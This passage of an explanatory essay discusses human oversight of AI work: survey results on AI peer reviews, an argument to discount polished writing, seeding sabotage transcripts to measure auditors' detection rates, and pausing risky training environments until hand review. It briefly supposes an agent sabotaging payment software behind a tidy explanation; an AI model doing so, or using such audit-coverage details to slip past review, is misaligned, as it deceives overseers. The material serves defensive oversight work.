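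People may also ignore AI help. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a survey of authors and reviewers after the AI conference AAAI added AI reviews to its 2026 round. Of the respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful, but only 13.8% said one had changed their view of a paper, and 49.4% thought the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. These opinions don't show whose judgement was better. People may also trust an AI too much, as happened in an experiment by Recchia and colleagues.

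Good writing is now nearly worthless to reviewers as a sign of good work. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that referees long took clear prose as a sign of clear thinking and a thorough description as a sign of thorough work. That did little harm while good writing took effort, but now that anyone can generate it, Kostakos proposes that referees mostly ignore the writing. The paper has no data, but its argument applies well to audits. An agent's tidy explanation of its change to the payment software is no evidence that the change is safe. Auditors would do better to start with the code, network logs and test results, and read the explanation last.

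With or without an assistant, the bank needs to know how good its auditors are, and real cases are too rare to measure this. Auditors who see one bad transcript every two weeks could stop recognising them without anybody noticing. Airports address this problem by projecting images of weapons into the scans of harmless bags and recording how many the officers spot. The bank can do the same with transcripts from its test team. Planting five cases among each week's 50 uses a tenth of the audit budget and gives 260 a year, enough to estimate a recognition rate of 80% to within about 5 percentage points. It also gives the auditors regular practice, provided that the planted cases resemble real sabotage and not just the test team's favourite tricks.

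If human review still can't keep up, either people review a smaller share of the work or the work waits. The software firm let the share fall. Anthropic has let at least some of its riskiest work wait. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks in 2026 and, when it resumed most of its training, kept some of them closed until staff could review them by hand. A rule like that keeps coverage at 100%, but the backlog can grow. If three new environments a week need a review and staff can finish two, the queue grows by 52 a year, and the pressure to open some of them without review grows too.
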